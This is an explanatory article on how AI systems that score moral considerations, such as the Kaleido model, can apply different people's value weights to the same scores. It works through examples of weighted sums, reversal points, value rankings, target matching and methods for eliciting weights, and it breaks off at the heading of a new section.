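# Applying different value weights to the same scored moral considerations

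## What does it mean to keep the scores and change the weights?

Machine moral judgment is the use of a computer program, today usually a language model, to assess whether an action is acceptable. Many such programs return a single answer. Others list the values, rights and duties that bear on the action, score each one, and then combine the scores. Working in these stages separates what is at stake from how much each consideration counts. Reweighting keeps the scores and lets a user, a community or a culture supply the weights. Two people can then put the same case to the same system, receive different answers, and trace the difference to particular weights.

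Suppose someone tells a lie to protect a friend's feelings. Honesty counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being counts in its favour. Each of these is a *consideration*, meaning a value, right or duty that bears on whether the action is acceptable. Every consideration has two scores, which are the same whoever is asking. The *relevance score*, from 0 to 1, measures how much the consideration bears on the case; honesty scores high here, and the friend's finances score close to 0. The *valence score* runs from -1 (opposes the action) to +1 (supports it). Multiplying relevance by valence gives the consideration's *contribution*. The *weights* are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and represent how much each consideration counts for a particular person or group. A full set of weights is the usual form of a *value profile*, a description of what a person or group cares about. Combining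 the weights and scores gives the *verdict*.

### Where the considerations and scores come from

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, use the same lie to illustrate Kaleido, a language model they trained. Given a situation, Kaleido generates considerations, classifies each by whether it is relevant and whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either, and writes a short explanation. For the lie, it classifies honesty and the friend's well-being as relevant and economic well-being as irrelevant. Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it. The full system generates 100 candidate considerations, discards those with low relevance, and then removes near-duplicates, which leaves about eight per situation.

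The training data, a collection named ValuePrism, came mostly from another model. The situations themselves are human: the authors started from 1.3 million queries that people had typed into the public demonstration of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral judgments, and filtered them down to 31,000. Lies told to friends to spare their feelings or keep the friendship formed one of the ten largest clusters, with 62 examples. For each situation the authors then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to list any values, rights and duties that people might hold, including conflicting ones, and to label each as supporting, opposing or either. The result was 218,000 considerations, about seven per situation. Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of the data. All three rated 91% of the considerations as good and 87% of the valence labels as correct. (A separate survey of 613 annotators asked whether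 people personally agreed with the considerations, which is a different matter.)

The relevance scores deserve more caution than those percentages suggest. ValuePrism has no human relevance ratings, so Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido using the considerations GPT-4 had listed for a situation as positive examples and considerations listed for other situations as negative ones. They acknowledge that the relevance score is therefore closer to an estimate of whether GPT-4 would have mentioned a consideration. When they asked 18 people about each of 700 considerations, the score correlated only weakly with the share who found the consideration relevant (0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model). The valence labels did better with human judges, and crowdworkers rated about 92% of those from the main version of Kaleido correct. When scores are held fixed, an error in one carries over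 into the verdict of every profile that gives that consideration any weight.

Kaleido also expresses valence as probabilities for the three labels, rather than as a single number from -1 to +1. Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from the probability of "supports" would put them on that scale, but it would not distinguish a consideration that might go either way from one with equal chances of supporting and opposing, since both would score 0.

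Scores change when the facts change. Sorensen and colleagues compare three versions of a situation in which Leticia kisses Marco. In the plain version, consent could support or oppose the kiss. If Marco does not agree, consent opposes it. If Marco is sick, health also opposes it, although health hardly matters in the other versions. Likewise, if the friend is about to make an expensive mistake because of the lie, the scores should change, and the verdict may change for everyone. If the facts stay the same and a different person consults the system, only the weights should change.

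### The arithmetic

The authors built Kaleido to make the values behind decisions explicit, and they write that its focus is not on making judgments. They do, however, add a decision step as an extension. It multiplies relevance by valence for each consideration and adds up the products. They describe this step as steerable, since users can give a weight of zero to any value that they do not wish to take into account. So Kaleido already allows a person to strike a consideration off the list. Reweighting adds the grades in between:

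verdict score = sum over all considerations of (weight × relevance × valence)

A negative total counts against the action, and a positive total counts in favor of it. This weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the scores, but there are other ways.

The following scores for the lie are invented, and serve only to show the calculation.

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
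| Honesty | 0.9 | -0.8 | -0.72 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.63 |
| Friend's right to know | 0.5 | -0.6 | -0.30 |
| Loyalty | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.30 |

With equal weights of 0.25, the verdict score is a quarter of the sum of the contributions:

0.25 × (-0.72 + 0.63 - 0.30 + 0.30) = -0.0225

The lie comes out as barely unacceptable. Kaleido's own unweighted sum would be -0.09, which is four times as far below zero.

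Now take a person for whom honesty counts double, with weights of 0.4 for honesty and 0.2 for each of the others:

(0.4 × -0.72) + (0.2 × 0.63) + (0.2 × -0.30) + (0.2 × 0.30) = -0.162

For a second person it is the friend's well-being that counts double, so the 0.4 moves there and honesty drops to 0.2:

(0.2 × -0.72) + (0.4 × 0.63) + (0.2 × -0.30) + (0.2 × 0.30) = +0.108

The total is against the lie under the first person's profile and in favor of it under the second person's, although the scores are identical. The right to know and loyalty cancel out in both sums because they have equal weights and opposite contributions. The whole difference therefore comes from moving 0.2 of weight from honesty to well-being, which shifts the total by 0.2 × (0.63 + 0.72), or 0.27. Removing honesty and dividing its weight equally among the other three considerations gives a total of +0.21.

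Weights matter most in a case like this one, where strong contributions nearly cancel. Sorensen and colleagues similarly reasoned that when values support different decisions, the final judgment may depend heavily on which value a person puts first. They tested this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's probability spreads over the possible answers. Their test cases included 687 moral scenarios that an earlier dataset classed as low in ambiguity and 680 that it classed as high. Higher entropy in the decision step's output was associated with greater ambiguity and, in a second dataset, with greater controversy, although Kaleido was not trained on either property. The finding supports the idea that conflict among scored considerations tracks disagreement among people, but the test did not use any individual's weights.

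The authors also compared the unweighted verdicts with crowd judgments of whether actions are acceptable. The verdicts were 77.9% and 75.4% accurate on two sets of cases, where always guessing the most common label would score about 50%. On the other two sets, they were only slightly more accurate than that baseline (64.4% against 63.1%, and 48.2% against 46.7%). Delphi, which was trained on such judgments, did better on all four. An unweighted sum is therefore a usable summary of the scores only in some settings. The documentation for ValuePrism restricts the data to research and rules out using it for real-world decisions or advice.

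### Pluralism about values is not relativism

The philosophical idea behind Kaleido is value pluralism, which holds that there are many basic values and that they do not all reduce to a single "supervalue", such as happiness. The opposite view, monism, holds that one core value underlies the rest. A system that gives different verdicts to different people can look like relativism, the view that no moral system is more correct than another, but Sorensen and colleagues explicitly separate pluralism from relativism and avoid taking a firm stance on either.

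A pluralist can accept that honesty and kindness are both real values, and that reasonable people balance them differently, and still say that someone who gives a friend's suffering no weight is making a mistake. This is consistent with using a weighted sum. The sum can be calculated with a weight of zero, but that doesn't show that every set of weights is equally good.

The formula fits pluralism less well in another respect. Many pluralists hold that values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for trading one off against another. A weighted sum needs such a scale, because it fixes how much well-being makes up for a given loss of honesty in the example above. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, concede this about trade-off functions in general, and add that most of machine learning is incompatible with the incommensurability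 view. A defender of weights could reasonably reply that they only describe how a person tends to decide when values conflict, but the total would then predict or express the person's decision rather than measure how right or wrong the lie is.

### Three aims for a pluralistic model

Even people who agree that a model should respect a variety of values may want different things from it. The *Roadmap* distinguishes three aims.

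*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the lie, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out the case for telling it and the case against. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive though inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The boundary is hard to draw, and drawing it badly produces false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent attempt that trains a single small model to cover several perspectives in its answers.

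*Steerable pluralism* means that a model follows a chosen value, perspective or profile. If someone gives honesty double weight, the model should return the verdict that follows from that weighting. According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the test is whether the output is faithful to the stated condition, not just whether it changes when the condition does. A model that judged every lie more harshly as soon as anyone mentioned honesty would fail this test, even though its output had changed.

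*Distributional pluralism* means reproducing the spread of answers in a population. If 60% of some group would accept the lie, the model should accept it in about 60% of its answers when it stands in for that group. This suits simulations and survey pilots. It is less suitable where a model's behaviour must be predictable, and it repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful. Standard training may also reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families with survey answers from the United States, Japan and Germany. The versions trained to follow instructions or human preferences were further from the human answers than the original versions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from the American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a measure where 0 means an identical spread.

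Reweighting directly serves steerable pluralism because it takes a value profile and returns the matching verdict. It can help with the other two aims only with additional information. Running many profiles through the formula would show which verdicts are possible, but someone would still have to decide which profiles are reasonable. Drawing profiles at random from a population would give a spread of verdicts, but that spread could resemble the real one only if the sample of people's weights were good and the scores were sound. Kaleido's list of considerations, before they are combined, is closer to the Overton aim, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* places it in that line of work.

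### Weighting considerations and weighting people

The word "weight" has a second use in this literature. In the formula above, a weight is attached to a consideration, such as honesty, and sets how much it counts for someone. When a system serves a group, a weight can also be attached to a person and set how much that person's view counts. The *Roadmap* treats the two separately. For objectives, it gives the linear form w₁o₁ + ... + wₙoₙ, in which each objective o has its own weight. For people, it describes a "jury" whose members each assign a number to a possible response, and a *welfare function* that combines those numbers into one. The welfare function might take the average, use only the worst-off member's number, or fall somewhere in between.

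The invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that in a group of 100, 45 people hold the profile that doubles honesty and 55 hold the profile that doubles the friend's well-being. In a vote, the lie is acceptable by 55 to 45. Averaging the verdict scores gives the opposite result:

(0.45 × -0.162) + (0.55 × 0.108) = -0.0135

The minority wins because its score lies further from zero. Everyone's view of honesty is the same in both calculations, and each person counts equally. Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rule risks a tyranny of the majority, that people with extreme scores can sway an average, and that the numbers different people report may not be comparable.

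A community profile can hide this step. Averaging the 100 sets of weights gives 0.29 for honesty, 0.31 for the friend's well-being and 0.2 for each of the other two considerations, and the formula then yields the same -0.0135. These four weights depend on the members' values and on a decision to count every member equally and to average instead of voting. Another community might have decided differently, but anyone who sees only the weights will read them as a statement about values.

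### Where a profile can enter

So far, the model has supplied the scores, and a separate calculation, which anyone can repeat by hand, has applied the profile's weights. We can therefore work out the effect of changing a weight in advance, as with the shift of 0.27 above.

A user can also supply a profile through the prompt. In this approach, called prompt-based steering, the user states the values in words or numbers, and the model reaches the verdict itself. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) formalizes this task by giving the model a scenario, a target perspective and candidate answers, and having it select the answer that best reflects the perspective. In one test, based on the Value Kaleidoscope data, the model sees a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a perspective, such as the right to life and well-being, and decides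 whether the perspective supports the action. This tests whether a model can reason from one named value at a time, which is closer to assigning a valence than to balancing several values against each other.

The description in a prompt doesn't have to contain weights. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) uses a model to infer a "value profile" from examples of a person's judgments. The profile is a written description of the values that could have led to those judgments. These profiles preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in the examples. Prose can express exceptions and conditions that four numbers cannot. Numbers in a prompt also have no guaranteed effect. If the prompt gives honesty a weight of 0.4, the result depends on how the model interprets 0.4, and the model may also change the score for how relevant honesty is, which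 was supposed to stay fixed.

The last place to apply weights is inside the model, through activation steering, which changes the model's internal numerical states while it runs to shift what it writes. In *Where Paths Split* (2026), the user supplies two weights that sum to 1, one for utilitarianism (judging actions by their consequences for overall welfare) and one for deontology (judging them by duties and rules). The method translates these weights into small edits at selected layers of the network. A separate scorer then estimates how far the finished text leans towards each theory, for comparison with the requested weights. These weights resemble those in the formula, but they apply to two whole theories, and the method produces no separate contributions from considerations such as honesty or loyalty that a reader could inspect.

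## When does a change of weights change the verdict?

Moving 0.2 of weight from honesty to the friend's well-being made the lie acceptable. Many changes of weight leave the verdict the same. Some bring the total closer to zero without crossing it, and in some cases no set of weights would reverse the verdict. When the scores are fixed, a short calculation shows which of these applies.

### The reversal point

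The weighted sum is linear in the weights, so moving a given amount of weight from one consideration to another changes the total by the same amount, whatever the starting weights. In the example, each 0.01 of weight moved from honesty to well-being adds 0.0135 to the total. If weight keeps moving in that direction, the total can cross zero only once. The profiles with a total of exactly zero form the boundary between approving and opposing profiles.

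To locate the boundary in the example, hold the friend's right to know and loyalty at 0.2 each. That leaves 0.6 for the other two considerations. If honesty gets a weight of h, well-being gets 0.6 - h, and the total is:

(h × -0.72) + ((0.6 - h) × 0.63) + (0.2 × -0.30) + (0.2 × 0.30) = 0.378 - 1.35h

This equals zero when h is 0.378 / 1.35, or 0.28. The verdict is against the lie when honesty's weight is above 0.28 and in favor of it when the weight is lower. The two people in the earlier example gave honesty weights of 0.4 and 0.2, so they reach opposite verdicts.

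If two people's weight profiles both lead to approval of the lie, any average of the two does as well, because the boundary is straight and a line between two points on the same side never crosses it. If their verdicts differ, the average could fall on either side.

Some cases have no reversal point. Since the weights sum to 1, the total is a weighted average of the contributions, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest. If every contribution is negative, the total is negative whatever the weights. If the signs are mixed, some profile will support each verdict, but it may have to be extreme. With contributions of -0.90 and +0.10, for example, the action is acceptable only to someone who puts more than 90% of the weight on the second consideration.

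People who disagree about weights can therefore still agree about an action. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes a dispute over which handgun bullet the Denver police should use. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and their opponents feared worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. The highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers more effectively than the standard one and was also less likely to injure. Anyone who cared about either quality had a reason to prefer it to the old bullet, and the city council accepted it. The choice between the new bullet and its other rivals did depend on the weights.

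### The share of weights behind each verdict

The reversal point also shows how much a verdict depends on whose profile the system uses. With the other two weights at 0.2, honesty can have any weight from 0 to 0.6. The lie is unacceptable from 0.28 to 0.6, which is 53% of that range. If it were unacceptable over 95% of the range, the choice of profile would rarely matter.

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) turned this idea into a general method for groups choosing among several options. The name stands for stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (later versions say "multicriteria"). The method works out which of the possible weights would make each option the preferred one, so group members don't have to state their preferences. It gives each option an acceptability index, which measures how wide a variety of weights supports the option, and a central weight vector,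 which represents the typical weights of its supporters. A verdict on a single action fits this scheme if we treat it as a choice between the action and an alternative whose total is 0.

In the example, the average weights are 0.44 for honesty and 0.16 for well-being among the opposing profiles, and 0.14 and 0.46 among the approving ones. A user who is surprised by a verdict could compare these averages with their own weights. The split hardly changes when all four weights vary, with 53% of all possible profiles opposing the lie and 47% approving.

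These percentages are shares of possible weightings, each treated as equally likely, rather than shares of people. In the group of 100 described earlier, 55 people held a profile that leads to approving of the lie, although most possible profiles lead to opposing it. The percentages also depend on how the considerations are divided up in the list. If honesty appeared twice under different names, with the same scores each time, the share of profiles that lead to approval would fall from 47% to 24%. So when Kaleido removes near-duplicates from its list, this also affects how robust a verdict appears.

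Errors in the scores also move the reversal point. Suppose that honesty's relevance should have been 0.75 instead of 0.9. Its contribution becomes -0.60, and the reversal point rises from 0.28 to about 0.31. A person who gives honesty and well-being 0.3 each would then get the opposite verdict. Lahdelma and colleagues represent uncertain inputs as probability distributions, and a later version of the method, *SMAA-2*, uses those distributions to compute confidence factors that describe how reliable the analysis is. Kaleido's relevance scores matched human ratings only weakly, so a system that used them should mark totals this close to zero as uncertain.

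Knowing which of two values a person weights more can settle a case that looks evenly split almost as well as knowing the exact weights. *Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2010) presents its method as an aid where information is uncertain, imprecise or partly missing. Suppose we know only that someone gives honesty at least as much weight as well-being, with the other two weights still at 0.2. Honesty then has a weight of at least 0.3, and the verdict is against the lie under every remaining profile. If we know instead that well-being has the greater weight, the verdict is in favor of the lie under about 93% of the remaining profiles.

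The method has been used in practice outside ethics. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a guide from a European project on medicines, describes tests of the method on three case studies that weighed a drug's benefits against its risks. According to the guide, the results are simple to interpret, but implementing the method takes more mathematical and computational knowledge.

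### Compromises that no weights can select

When a person has to choose among several actions, the weighted sum has a limitation that no choice of weights can remove. Suppose the three possible answers to the friend are the blunt truth, a kind lie and a tactful half-truth. The invented scores below measure each answer's honesty and kindness from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Total, honesty weighted 0.7 | Total, equal weights | Distance from target (0.5, 0.5) |
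|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Kind lie | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Half-truth | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The two weights sum to 1, and the half-truth has the same score on both considerations, so its total is 0.45 under any weights. At least one weight must be 0.5 or more, so either the blunt truth or the kind lie always totals at least 0.5 and beats the half-truth. Someone who cares equally about honesty and kindness and dislikes both extremes therefore cannot express that preference with weights. If the half-truth scored 0.55 on both considerations, it would win whenever honesty's weight was between 0.45 and 0.55. With two considerations, a compromise can win outright only if its scores lie above the straight line joining the scores of the options on either side of it.

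This also happens with real options. Dawes notes that eight of the Denver bullets lay on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other bullet matched or beat them on both stopping power and safety. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, re-examined the ratings of all 80 bullets and found only three that a weighted sum could select. The two counts imply that five bullets were reasonable compromises that no weights would have chosen. Of the three that could win, the least injurious wins if stopping power's weight is below 0.33, the most powerful wins if it is above 0.54, and an intermediate bullet wins between those values. Equal weights select the intermediate bullet, which wins over the narrowest range of weights.

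An option that never comes first may still be acceptable to most people. *SMAA-2* takes every rank into account, not only first place. The half-truth comes second under 90% of possible weights and last under the other 10%. The blunt truth and the kind lie each come last under 45%. A group that wants an answer few members would strongly reject might therefore choose the half-truth, but it would be using a different rule.

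### Matching a target

One such rule is target matching, in which the profile sets a desired level for each consideration and the system chooses the option whose scores are closest to those levels. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to moral and stylistic attributes. A language model scores each possible response on each attribute, and a separate calculation finds the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between those scores and the target. As with reweighting, the same scores can be used with any profile.

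With two considerations, the distance is:

distance = √((honesty score - honesty target)² + (kindness score - kindness target)²)

For a target of (0.5, 0.5), the half-truth is by far the closest of the three answers. Target matching can select any option, since a target equal to an option's scores puts that option at a distance of 0.

Target matching can select an option that is worse than an available alternative. For example, the target might be 0.6 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness. One answer has exactly those scores, and another scores 1 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness. The second answer is more honest and equally kind, but target matching selects the first because the second is 0.4 away from the target. A weighted sum would select the second if honesty had any positive weight.

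Whether this is a mistake depends on what the person meant by 0.6. Adams and colleagues include verbosity among their attributes, and a reader may well want a moderately long answer and dislike a very long one. They also include correctness, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a less correct answer. For most moral considerations, a level of 0.6 probably means "at least this much". A designer could allow for that by measuring only shortfalls. The two answers would then tie, and a weighted sum could break the tie in favour of the more honest one.

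A target also doesn't specify how important each consideration is. Under the target (0.5, 0.5), falling 0.2 short on honesty counts the same as falling 0.2 short on kindness. Adams and colleagues point out that other matching rules could weigh the attributes differently for different users or contexts. A profile for such a rule would need both a level and a weight for each consideration.

### Ranking values instead of weighting them

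Many people would say that life comes before property, but not how many times more it counts. A ranking requires only the order. In the simplest version, the highest-ranked consideration decides the verdict and the others only break ties. This can give a different verdict from weights in the same order. Suppose loyalty has a weight of 0.28 and the other three considerations in the example of the lie have 0.24 each. The total is -0.0096, so the lie is narrowly unacceptable. Under a strict ranking with loyalty first, the lie is acceptable, because loyalty supports it and nothing ranked lower can outweigh that. The half-truth does no better under a ranking than under the weighted sum, because putting honesty first selects the blunt truth and putting kindness first selects the kind lie.

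Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, starts from a set of arguments, records which of them attack which others, and links each to the value it promotes. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Otherwise it succeeds, provided that the attacking argument itself survives.

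His main example is an older puzzle about two diabetics. Hal loses his insulin through no fault of his own and, before he collapses into a coma, enters Carla's house and uses some of hers. Bench-Capon sets out the debate in four arguments:

- A: Hal is justified, because a person may use another's property to save their own life (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe property rights (property). This attacks A.
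- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property). This attacks B.
- D: Nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal may take the insulin even if he can't pay (life). This attacks C.

With only the first three arguments, both rankings give the same result. Nothing attacks C, and C defeats B because both rest on property, so A stands. Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla. When D is added, the result depends on the ranking. If property comes first, D's attack on C fails and the result stays the same. If life comes first, D defeats C and Hal owes nothing. B then survives, but it cannot defeat A, because A rests on the higher-ranked value. Hal may therefore take the insulin under both rankings, which differ only on whether he must compensate Carla.

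Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if it survives for every audience, and *subjectively acceptable* if it survives for some. Objective acceptability is similar to having contributions that all share a sign, because in both cases people with different priorities can accept the same conclusion. However, A survives for different reasons depending on the ranking.

Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first. If Carla has plenty of insulin, the objection that Hal put her life at risk therefore fails for every audience. An audience may rank property above life, but it may not reject a fact because it is inconvenient. Fixed scores play the same role in reweighting.

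Rankings have drawbacks too. Four values can be ordered in 24 ways and eight in 40,320, and Kaleido lists about eight considerations for one situation. Bench-Capon argues that most disputes involve few values and that checking one argument rarely requires every order. His method also links each argument to a single value, though *Preference based argumentation* extends it to arguments that promote several. More fundamentally, a ranking contains no information about amounts, so a small gain in a higher value defeats a large loss in a lower one. Anyone who finds that unreasonable in some cases will need weights or something like them.

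### Why equal weights often predict so well

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models: It Don't Make No Nevermind*, argued that equal weights can replace the best-fitting ones in a prediction formula with very little loss of accuracy. This classic finding in psychology seems to suggest that the exact weights hardly matter.

Dawes tried to predict staff ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon from three facts on their application forms: an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and how selective their college had been. When he fitted the weights on half of the students and tested them on the rest, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. The admissions committee's own judgments had a correlation of 0.19, although only 23 students could be compared. Equal weights also did slightly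 better than fitted ones in predicting the grades of 90 students in Illinois, at 0.60 against 0.57. They did worse in predicting whether 861 psychiatric patients would later be diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis, at 0.34 against 0.46.

His most memorable formula, which is even cruder, predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford retold the story in a June 2026 column, *The surprising power of simple predictions*.

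One reason for these results is that fitted weights pick up accidents in the data, which then mislead when the formula is applied to new cases. Equal weights avoid this because they aren't fitted to data. The other reason is that the predictors are correlated. Wainer requires every predictor to point in a known direction and to be positively correlated with the others, so that someone who scores high on one tends to score high on the rest. For example, strong students usually have both good exam scores and good grades, so a formula will put roughly the same people at the top whichever of the two it emphasises.

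Moral considerations in a hard case are related in the opposite way. Imagine two people who judge the same set of options on two considerations. One gives the first consideration twice the weight of the second, and the other does the reverse. If the scores on each consideration are equally spread out, and r is the correlation between them, the correlation between the two people's totals is:

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

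At r = 0.5, this gives 0.93, so the two people largely agree. At r = 0, it gives 0.80, which Dawes also reports. At r = -0.8, it gives 0, and below that, options that one person rates highly tend to get low ratings from the other. McClelland puts the correlation for the Denver bullets at -0.98, which would lower the two people's agreement to -0.83.

McClelland argues that negative correlations between scores are normal when people make decisions, as opposed to predictions. An admissions committee can easily choose an applicant with high exam scores and high grades over one who is weak on both, but it needs help with applicants who are strong on one and weak on the other. Once we remove every option that is worse than some rival on at least one count and better on none, any remaining option that beats another on one count is worse on a different one. Stillwell and Edwards likewise found that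 removing such options makes the result sensitive to the weights.

The losses can be large. For someone who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7, the bullet that ranks first under equal weights is worth 65% as much as the best one available. McClelland also describes the Automobile Club of Southern California's system for rating 24 cars on 11 attributes. By the club's own weights, the best car scored 68 points, and the car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59. Weights based only on the order of importance gave the same top car as the club's full set. He concludes that inexact weights usually lead to little loss of value as long as their order is right. This fits the example of the lie, where knowing whether honesty or well-being came first nearly settled the verdict.

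In most everyday cases, the moral considerations favor the same verdict, so two people with very different weights will both reach it. When researchers test a system on many cases at once, a high overall rate of agreement between two weight profiles could therefore hide frequent disagreement on the few cases where strong considerations conflict.

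## What does a weight measure, and how is it obtained from a person or a community?

The weights in the examples so far were invented. A working system has to get them from someone, and that person can give sensible weights only if they know what the numbers refer to. In the formula, a weight multiplies a score, so it has meaning only relative to the scale of that score. A weight of 0.25 for honesty therefore doesn't, on its own, measure how much someone cares about honesty.

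### A weight is an exchange rate between scales

Suppose the designers of a system redefine the honesty scale so that -1 stands for a deception twice as serious as before. The lie to the friend is the same lie, but its valence score halves from -0.8 to -0.4, and honesty's contribution goes from -0.72 to -0.36. With equal weights, the total is now:

0.25 × (-0.36 + 0.63 - 0.30 + 0.30) = +0.0675

The total used to be -0.0225, so the verdict has reversed, though nobody's values have changed.

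To undo this, honesty's weight must double relative to the others. Doubling one of four equal weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.4 for honesty and 0.2 for each of the rest. The total is then -0.018, and the lie is unacceptable again. But these are also the weights of the person in the earlier example for whom honesty counted double. They describe someone who puts honesty first on the old scale, but someone who treats all four considerations alike on the new one. Copying a profile to another system without its scales can therefore change what the weights mean.

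The rate at which a person would trade one thing for another should stay the same. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another. With weights of 0.4 for honesty and 0.2 for well-being, a loss of 0.1 on the honesty score is offset by a gain of 0.2 on the well-being score. We can ask the person how much happier the friend would have to be to justify a somewhat bigger lie.

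The question makes sense only if the scores measure amounts. Kaleido's valence scores come from the probabilities that a consideration supports or opposes an action, so they reflect the model's confidence in the direction. A trivial lie and a grave one could both score -0.95, because honesty clearly opposes both. Unless the relevance score differs between the two lies, a weight on honesty will penalise them equally, however carefully someone chose the weight.

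### Importance ratings and swing weights

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide for policy analysts, warns against setting weights by asking people how important each consideration is to them, although this is the easiest way to get them. In its example, most buyers of a family car would call safety highly important, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps to choose between them.

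The guide recommends *swing weighting*. Participants first pick the criterion on which the difference between the worst and the best option matters most to them, and give it 100. They then rate every other criterion's worst-to-best difference against that one, so a difference that matters half as much gets 50. Dividing each number by the total gives weights that sum to 1. INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, uses normalised swing weights in a weighted sum and cites Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook for the approach. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who are unfamiliar with the mathematics still set weights by importance alone.

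For the lie, an interviewer would describe an answer to the friend that is as bad as the scales allow on all four considerations, and then ask which consideration the person would most want to move from worst to best. Someone who gives that move 100 for honesty and 50 for each of the others gets weights of 0.4 for honesty and 0.2 for each of the others. If the worst case on the honesty scale were only a white lie, the same person might give honesty 50 as well, and all four weights would be 0.25.

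### People adjust too little

In theory, a criterion's weight should shrink in proportion to the range between its worst and best options. If that range shrinks to a third of its former size, and the scale is stretched so that the two options still score 0 and 10, the weight should fall to a third of its former value. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the range and found that people adjusted their weights less than this under both methods they tested. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results from this and similar experiments. On an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34.

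The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. According to Monat, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the index and swing weights scored 0.62. Explicit trade-offs between criteria did best, at 0.63 to 0.78, but they also gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did.

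Monat's example shows the effect of a partial adjustment. A buyer choosing among three cars gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The cars cost almost the same, but a price scale running from the worst to the best of the three turns a $200 difference into a 10-point difference. The totals below follow from his scores and weights.

| Car | Price | Total, weights unadjusted | Total, adjusted at 0.62 | Total, fully adjusted |
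|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | $16,100 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| Saturn | $16,000 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Cavalier | $15,900 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 1.8 |

The Accord is better than the Cavalier on everything except price, and few buyers would give all that up to save $200. Full adjustment cuts the weight of price to 0.18 and puts the Accord first. With an adjustment of 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weighting, the Cavalier still ranks first by a narrow margin.

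Monat concludes that the scales should change instead of the questions. He would set the ends of each scale by the buyer's own standards, such as what the buyer considers a terrible and an excellent price, regardless of which cars are on offer. He would then use plain importance weights. His case rests partly on experiments by Beattie and Baron, who found no sensitivity to range in five of six. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not relate to anything they knew. Beattie and Baron suggested that people have "true" weights that do not vary with context, possibly for moral reasons.

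This matters for moral judgment because one profile has to serve for many cases. If -1 on honesty always stands for the same degree of dishonesty, the scale doesn't change with the options, and the buyer's problem doesn't arise. But an importance rating will still be wrong if the person has a different worst case in mind from the designers. Someone who thinks of perjury when rating honesty and someone who thinks of insincere compliments about a haircut could give the same number but mean very different things. The remedy is to describe both ends of every scale when asking for the weights.

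### Questionnaires

Psychologists have standard questionnaires about values, and a system could convert the answers into weights. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Schwartz's theory of basic values lists ten values, including benevolence, conformity, achievement and security. Respondents typically rate each item on a short numerical scale, and dividing each rating by their sum gives numbers that look like weights.

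Converting questionnaire ratings into weights assumes that a rating of 4 means twice as much as a rating of 2, when the respondent may only have meant "more". It also assumes that respondents had in mind the endpoints of the system's scales, though they have never seen those scales. A cautious designer would use a questionnaire only to rank a person's values, which McClelland found is often enough. Because the questions are about values in general rather than the case being judged, the designer would still have to test the weights against verdicts the same people had given.

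### Choices between cases

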